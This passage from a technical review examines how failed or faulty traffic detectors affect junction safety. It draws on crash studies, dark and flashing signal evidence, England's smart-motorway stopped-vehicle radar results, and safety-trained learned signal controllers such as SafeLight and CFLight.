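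Split failures and entries on yellow rose together. On the report's fitted curve, an approach with one split failure an hour has about 16 vehicles an hour entering on yellow, and one with ten has about 40. Busy approaches have more of both, so impatience may explain only part of the link. The two measures were so closely linked that the researchers couldn't separate their effects on crashes.

The evidence on red-light running is weaker, partly because of bad detector data. Approaches with more recorded entries on red had fewer crashes. Bonneson and colleagues found the opposite in 2002 when they compared observed violations with crash records on 12 approaches. The National Academies researchers suspect that the detectors had counted many right turns on red, which are relatively safe, and they dropped the measure. Only the Utah sites had detectors that could supply the yellow and red data.

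The evidence on queues that spill into other junctions comes from simulations of delay, such as Chen and colleagues' tests of I-SIG. On a real road, fast traffic could run into the back of such a queue. An ambulance could also get stuck in it, although a siren and signal priority might shorten its wait. The I-SIG tests did not measure crashes or emergency response times.

### Slow walkers and fast cars

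A push button that fails to register a pedestrian is a dead detector. If nothing else calls the walk signal, the person waits until they give up and cross in a gap in the traffic. This could plausibly lead to injuries, but the National Academies results don't identify people who gave up waiting, so they can't show how often it does.

Some crossings also use sensors to hold traffic while someone is still on the road. On a 60-foot road, someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs 24 seconds to cross, but the usual crossing time is 17 seconds. If the sensor misses that person, they still have about 17 feet to go when the time ends, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. A sensor that always reports someone on the crossing fails more safely, because drivers wait longer than necessary but nobody loses crossing time.

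A working upstream detector normally prevents fast drivers from being caught where they can neither stop in time nor reach the junction before the light turns red, but a stuck detector can't. At 50 mph, the standard formula gives a yellow of 4.7 seconds. Suppose the yellow starts when a car is 350 feet from the junction and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, half a second longer than the formula assumes. At the formula's braking rate, the car needs 379 feet to stop. If the driver carries on instead, the car reaches the junction just after the light turns red.

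The all-red time still protects a car that enters slightly late, and a driver who brakes hard may stop in time but get hit from behind. In a study of 42 approaches in Florida, cited in the National Academies report, Yuan and colleagues (2020) found higher odds of a crash when more traffic arrived during the yellow. That supports the link between badly timed yellows and crashes, but not the link between a stuck detector and badly timed yellows.

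### What working adaptive signals are worth

The crash benefit of adaptive signals gives a rough estimate of what a city loses when their detectors fail. Avelar, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, studied urban corridors in three US states:

| State | Type of crash | Change with adaptive signals |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | All | −13.3% |
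| Virginia | Fatal and severe | −35.8% |
| Virginia | Angle | −39.6% |
| Florida and Texas | All | No clear change |
| Florida and Texas | Rear-end | −44% |

The evidence for the 13.3% reduction is weaker than for the two larger Virginia reductions because it was significant only at the 10% level. The CMF Clearinghouse, a US federal database of crash effects, lists a similar 13% reduction in multiple-vehicle crashes from a 2018 study by Khattak and colleagues. That estimate has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 24%.

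Suppose a junction would have ten crashes a year without adaptive control and 8.7 with it. If failed detectors put it back on its old timings for one month a year, it would lose a twelfth of the benefit and have about one extra crash every nine years. A city with 500 such junctions would have about 55 extra crashes a year. This increase would matter across the city, even though it would be too small to notice at any one junction.

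This estimate could be too low because it assumes that a failure only returns the junction to its earlier level of safety. The stored timetable may be out of date, and a controller that still relies on a dead detector could be less safe than any timetable. The estimate could also be too high, because the Florida and Texas results suggest that some cities would lose little except protection from rear-end crashes. *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections* also notes that the safety effects of adaptive signals vary between installations. These studies don't establish the effect of learned controllers, which may time green lights quite differently.

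This uncertainty affects the case for buying such systems. Avelar and colleagues estimate benefits at about 66 times the cost if the Virginia crash reduction applies, and about 25 times if there is no safety benefit. About three-fifths of the higher figure comes from a reduction in crashes that a city may not see.

### Dark and flashing signals

When a conflict monitor trips or the power fails, drivers have to decide for themselves who goes first. The best measurements of the risk come from the US practice of setting signals to flash yellow on the main road and red on the side road late at night, to save energy and reduce delay. *Safety Evaluation of Discontinuing Late-Night Flash Operations at Signalized Intersections* explains that many agencies later returned to normal signals because of safety concerns.

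The CMF Clearinghouse's *Replace Night-Time Flash with Steady Operation* reports a 53% reduction in crashes when signals that flashed at night were switched to normal operation, based on a 2013 study by Lan and Srinivasan. This means flashing signals had about 2.1 times as many crashes as normal ones. An earlier estimate, in the CMF Clearinghouse's *Replace night-time flash with steady operation*, is a 35% reduction in night-time crashes, but its adjusted margin of error includes no effect.

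These figures don't carry over directly to signals that flash because of a fault, which may happen at any hour, in heavier traffic and with drivers who don't expect it. The pattern of the flash also seems to matter. Watson (2007), in *Statistical analysis of crashes occurring at intersections in malfunction flash*, reports that in earlier studies yellow and red flashing led to more right-angle collisions, while flashing red on every approach did not have significantly higher crash rates than normal operation. Watson suggests using only all-red flashing for malfunctions, which delays the main road more but requires every driver to stop.

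The evidence on completely dark signals is harder to interpret. In *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, Harding, Tarr and colleagues cite a review of more than 26,000 crashes at Ohio junctions with signals, in which only 17 reports gave a dark signal as a possible cause. That is about one crash in 1,500, but signals are rarely dark, so the risk while they are dark could still be high. It was nearly six times normal if the average signal was dark for one hour a year, but about normal if it was dark for six. The count alone can't show which is closer to the truth without data on how long the signals were dark.

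Harding and colleagues studied crashes in California in autumn 2019, when utilities cut power to prevent wildfires. They expected more crashes, but counties with the most customers cut off had 7% fewer crashes per resident than on days without power cuts. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured crashes per mile driven on freeways.

The result doesn't show that dark signals are safe. Utilities had to warn customers in advance, and many people may have stayed at home. Some signals had batteries, which often last four to eight hours. The study also counted crashes across whole counties, including crashes far from any signal. On the median day with a power cut, the outage was equivalent to only 3.4% of a county's households losing power for the full day. If crashes had doubled in an area with that share of the county's crashes, the county total would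 have risen by about 3%, which is easy to miss.

Drivers may also have slowed down. During a power cut in the Netherlands in 2015, traffic speeds fell by 40%, according to a study that Harding and colleagues cite.

Safety outcomes looked worse after an unplanned signal failure in Houston. *Traffic crashes, injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl* reports that 12 people, including a nine-year-old, were severely injured at traffic lights in the week after the storm. Many crashes happened where lights were dark or blinking. But a hurricane also changes where people drive and leaves debris on the road, so the signal failures may not explain the whole increase.

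### The Orpington collision

In the winter of 2023–24, two cars collided in Orpington, south London, at a junction where vandals had cut down the traffic lights hours earlier. The vandals were apparently protesting against London's low-emission zone, whose cameras they also attacked. According to The Independent's *Children injured in crash after ‘blade runners’ cut down traffic lights*, five sets of lights in the area were damaged. Medical staff assessed two children, and police said their injuries were not life-threatening.

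Chief Inspector Priya Shome said the crash happened "at the location of one of the damaged traffic lights" and that the vandals were putting the public at risk. Two police units spent that morning managing traffic instead of answering emergency calls.

The missing signal is a plausible cause of the crash, because signals normally keep conflicting traffic apart. But The Independent doesn't report an investigation into which driver failed to give way, how fast the cars were going or what instructions the drivers had received. Police were already managing the traffic when the cars collided. Crashes also happen at junctions with working lights, so one crash can't show how much the damage raised the risk.

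The Orpington case involved destroyed signals, with no false data or learned software, so it is better evidence about dark signals than about bad sensor readings. Junctions that lost only their detectors to vandals in 2026 could still run on fixed timings.

### Stopped vehicles on England's smart motorways

The best-documented case in which lives depend on sensor performance is the detection of stopped vehicles on England's "all lane running" motorways. The former hard shoulder on these roads is a permanent traffic lane, so a driver who breaks down may stop in front of fast traffic. Radar monitors the road for stopped vehicles and alerts control-room staff, who can close the lane and warn other drivers. The system automates detection but is not a learned controller.

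National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, set three targets for the system, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) monitors them. Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022) reports that in the first results, the system detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles against a target of at least 80%. No region met the target, and the lowest regional rate was 59.6%.

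National Highways changed the software. The table shows results since then, from ORR's report on the first tests of the fix and ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026).

| Test | Vehicles detected (target: at least 80%) | Share of alerts that were false (target: below 15%) | Average time to alert (target: 20 seconds or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sites after the fix, 2023 | 91–97% | 1–10% | 5.8–9.7 seconds |
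| 12 sites, 2024 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
| 25 sites, 2025 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

The first three sites performed better than the network as a whole. Highways Magazine found that one site in four still failed the core requirements in the 2023 retests, and that the worst had a detection rate of only 66%. Ames (2025) reports in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* that a third of the systems tested in 2024 missed the minimum detection rate, as did six out of 25 in 2025.

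National averages also don't show the combined effect of missed and late detections. In the 2025 tests, 926 vehicles stopped. The radar detected 786 of them, and 88% of those detections came within 20 seconds. The system therefore met all three targets but raised an alert within 20 seconds for only about 75% of the stopped vehicles. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, about seven would reach a stopped car in that time, before control-room staff had begun to respond.

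If each detected vehicle set off one alert, the 5% false-alarm figure would mean about 41 false alerts in a day across all 25 sites, or fewer than two per site. Staff can check that many on camera.

Some site results rest on small samples because each test lasts only 24 hours. In 2025, one stretch of the M1 missed the detection target for the third year running, with 22 of 29 vehicles detected (76%). Two more detections would have met the target. A major strength of the test is that it compares the radar with camera footage, since the radar's own records would not show the vehicles it had missed.

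#### Outages and casualties

A detector can't work during a power cut. ORR counted 280 outages on these motorways in 2025, up from 266 the year before. Power failures caused 207 of them, and computer or communication systems caused the other 73. Some power cuts in the 2024 records affected no road equipment, so not every outage mattered to drivers. The detection system was available 98.7% of the time, above its 98% target, but the remaining 1.3% adds up to nearly five days a year. During outages, National Highways may lower speed limits, close lanes or send out more patrols.

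In 2024, 1,931 people died or suffered serious injuries on England's motorways and major A-roads. This total does not separate out people hit after a missed or late alert. It covers the whole network, and smart motorways make up less than a tenth of that network's length. A driver can also hit a stopped car even when the alert arrives on time.

The official response went well beyond the software. In April 2023, the government cancelled all new smart motorways, citing cost and low public confidence. National Highways finished adding 151 emergency areas to existing smart motorways in 2025 and committed £105 million to making cameras, signs and other equipment more reliable. The equipment work was running more than a year late in early 2026.

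It is still uncertain whether these measures have made the roads safer, and ORR doesn't expect firm conclusions before 2028. Recorded stops in live lanes rose after the roadworks ended in 2025, and National Highways thinks better detection may be one reason. Improved sensors can make a road look more dangerous by recording stops that were previously missed.

### Measuring danger before a crash

Crashes at a single junction are rare, so researchers often count near misses instead. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction:

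time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car is 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. Researchers count a conflict each time this value drops below a chosen limit, such as 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision misses some dangerous situations. A car 2 metres behind another at exactly the same speed has no closing speed, so its time to collision is infinite, even though it would crash if the car in front stopped suddenly. The measure also relies on sensor data, so a faulty detector can both cause a conflict and keep it from being counted. If two cars are 20 metres apart and closing at 14 metres per second, but the radar reports 10, the system records a time to collision of 2 seconds, which counts as safe, when the true time is 1.4 seconds.

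Unreliable sensor data matters more as cities give sensors a direct safety role. UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* (2026) describes a $5.7 million project that will use cameras and radar to predict collisions, warn people and, in emergencies, adjust traffic lights to give them more time to clear a junction. The project aims to reduce collisions by 10–25%. There are no results yet, and tests will start on a closed course.

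Robustness research has mostly measured traffic performance rather than safety. Rodrigues and Azevedo, Shi and colleagues, *MDRC* and Al Rafi and colleagues all judge their controllers mainly by travel time. Kwesiga and colleagues report delay, and Saleh and colleagues report waiting time. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) addresses safety with a fixed 5-second clearance interval between non-conflicting phases and trains for traffic performance.

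### Learned controllers trained for safety

A few researchers have trained controllers to avoid collisions as well as delay. Their results show why travel time is a poor substitute for safety, even when every sensor reading is correct.

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022) focuses on left turns in countries that drive on the right. In a protected turn, oncoming traffic has a red light. Permitted turns save time but allow collisions, because oncoming traffic also has a green light and the turning driver must find a gap. SafeLight uses rules from traffic engineering to judge when a permitted turn is too dangerous, for example when oncoming traffic is faster than 45 mph. One version blocks the unsafe choice before it reaches the lights. Others penalise it during training, either in the reward or in the error that the network learns to reduce.

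The researchers made simulated drivers aggressive enough to crash, so the collision counts in the table are useful only for comparison. They are averages over ten runs.

| Controller | Average delay (seconds) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety training | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Fixed-time | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| SafeLight, unsafe choices blocked | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight, penalty in the reward | 16.6 | 0.0 |
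| SafeLight, penalty in the training error | 13.1 | 3.8 |

The ordinary learned controller had the shortest delay but 3.5 times as many collisions as the timetable. It would have ranked first in a study that reported only delay. Blocking unsafe turns removed nearly all the collisions and kept delay well below the timetable's. In the researchers' other tests, the few remaining collisions involved vehicles that entered on yellow, which the left-turn rules don't cover.

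*CFLight* (Li, Liu et al., 2025), which has the same first author as RobustLight, trains the controller on alternatives to its mistakes. When a collision happens in training, the software goes back to the moment before it, and a second model predicts what would have happened under each of the other signal phases. The controller also trains on those predictions. If the chosen phase led to two collisions and an alternative would have led to none, the alternative scores higher.

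The headline result is 93.1% fewer collisions than an ordinary learned controller. It comes from one version at one artificial junction, and the other columns make it less impressive:

| Controller | Average delay (seconds) | Vehicles through | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no safety training | 4.2 | 1,786 | 19.0 |
| Fixed-time | 31.2 | 1,782 | 7.6 |
| CFLight, safety in the reward | 8.7 | 1,803 | 2.5 |
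| CFLight, safety in the training error | 29.9 | 1,107 | 1.3 |

At a simulated junction in Cologne, one version of the controller had 5.3 collisions, compared with 40.1 for the ordinary learned controller and 35.1 for the timetable. That is 87% fewer than the ordinary learned controller, with no loss of traffic, though the results varied a lot between runs. Another version had the fewest collisions, but it let 38% fewer vehicles through and its delay was almost as long as the timetable's, so a city would probably prefer the first version.

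Neither controller has been tested with failed detectors. In both studies, the simulated junction detects vehicles accurately. Li and colleagues added random noise, and collisions rose slightly at the highest noise level. But they used the noise to test the effect of errors in the model that predicts alternatives, not to simulate a dead camera or a queue missing from the data.

Bad readings could be dangerous here because the decision to allow a permitted turn depends on them. Suppose oncoming traffic is travelling at 50 mph and a faulty radar reports 40. SafeLight's 45 mph rule would then let drivers turn across that traffic. The conflict monitor wouldn't intervene, since the lights for a permitted turn are a legal combination, and the clearance interval wouldn't help while both streams had green. A junction that always protects its left turns would avoid this failure, but drivers would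 wait longer.
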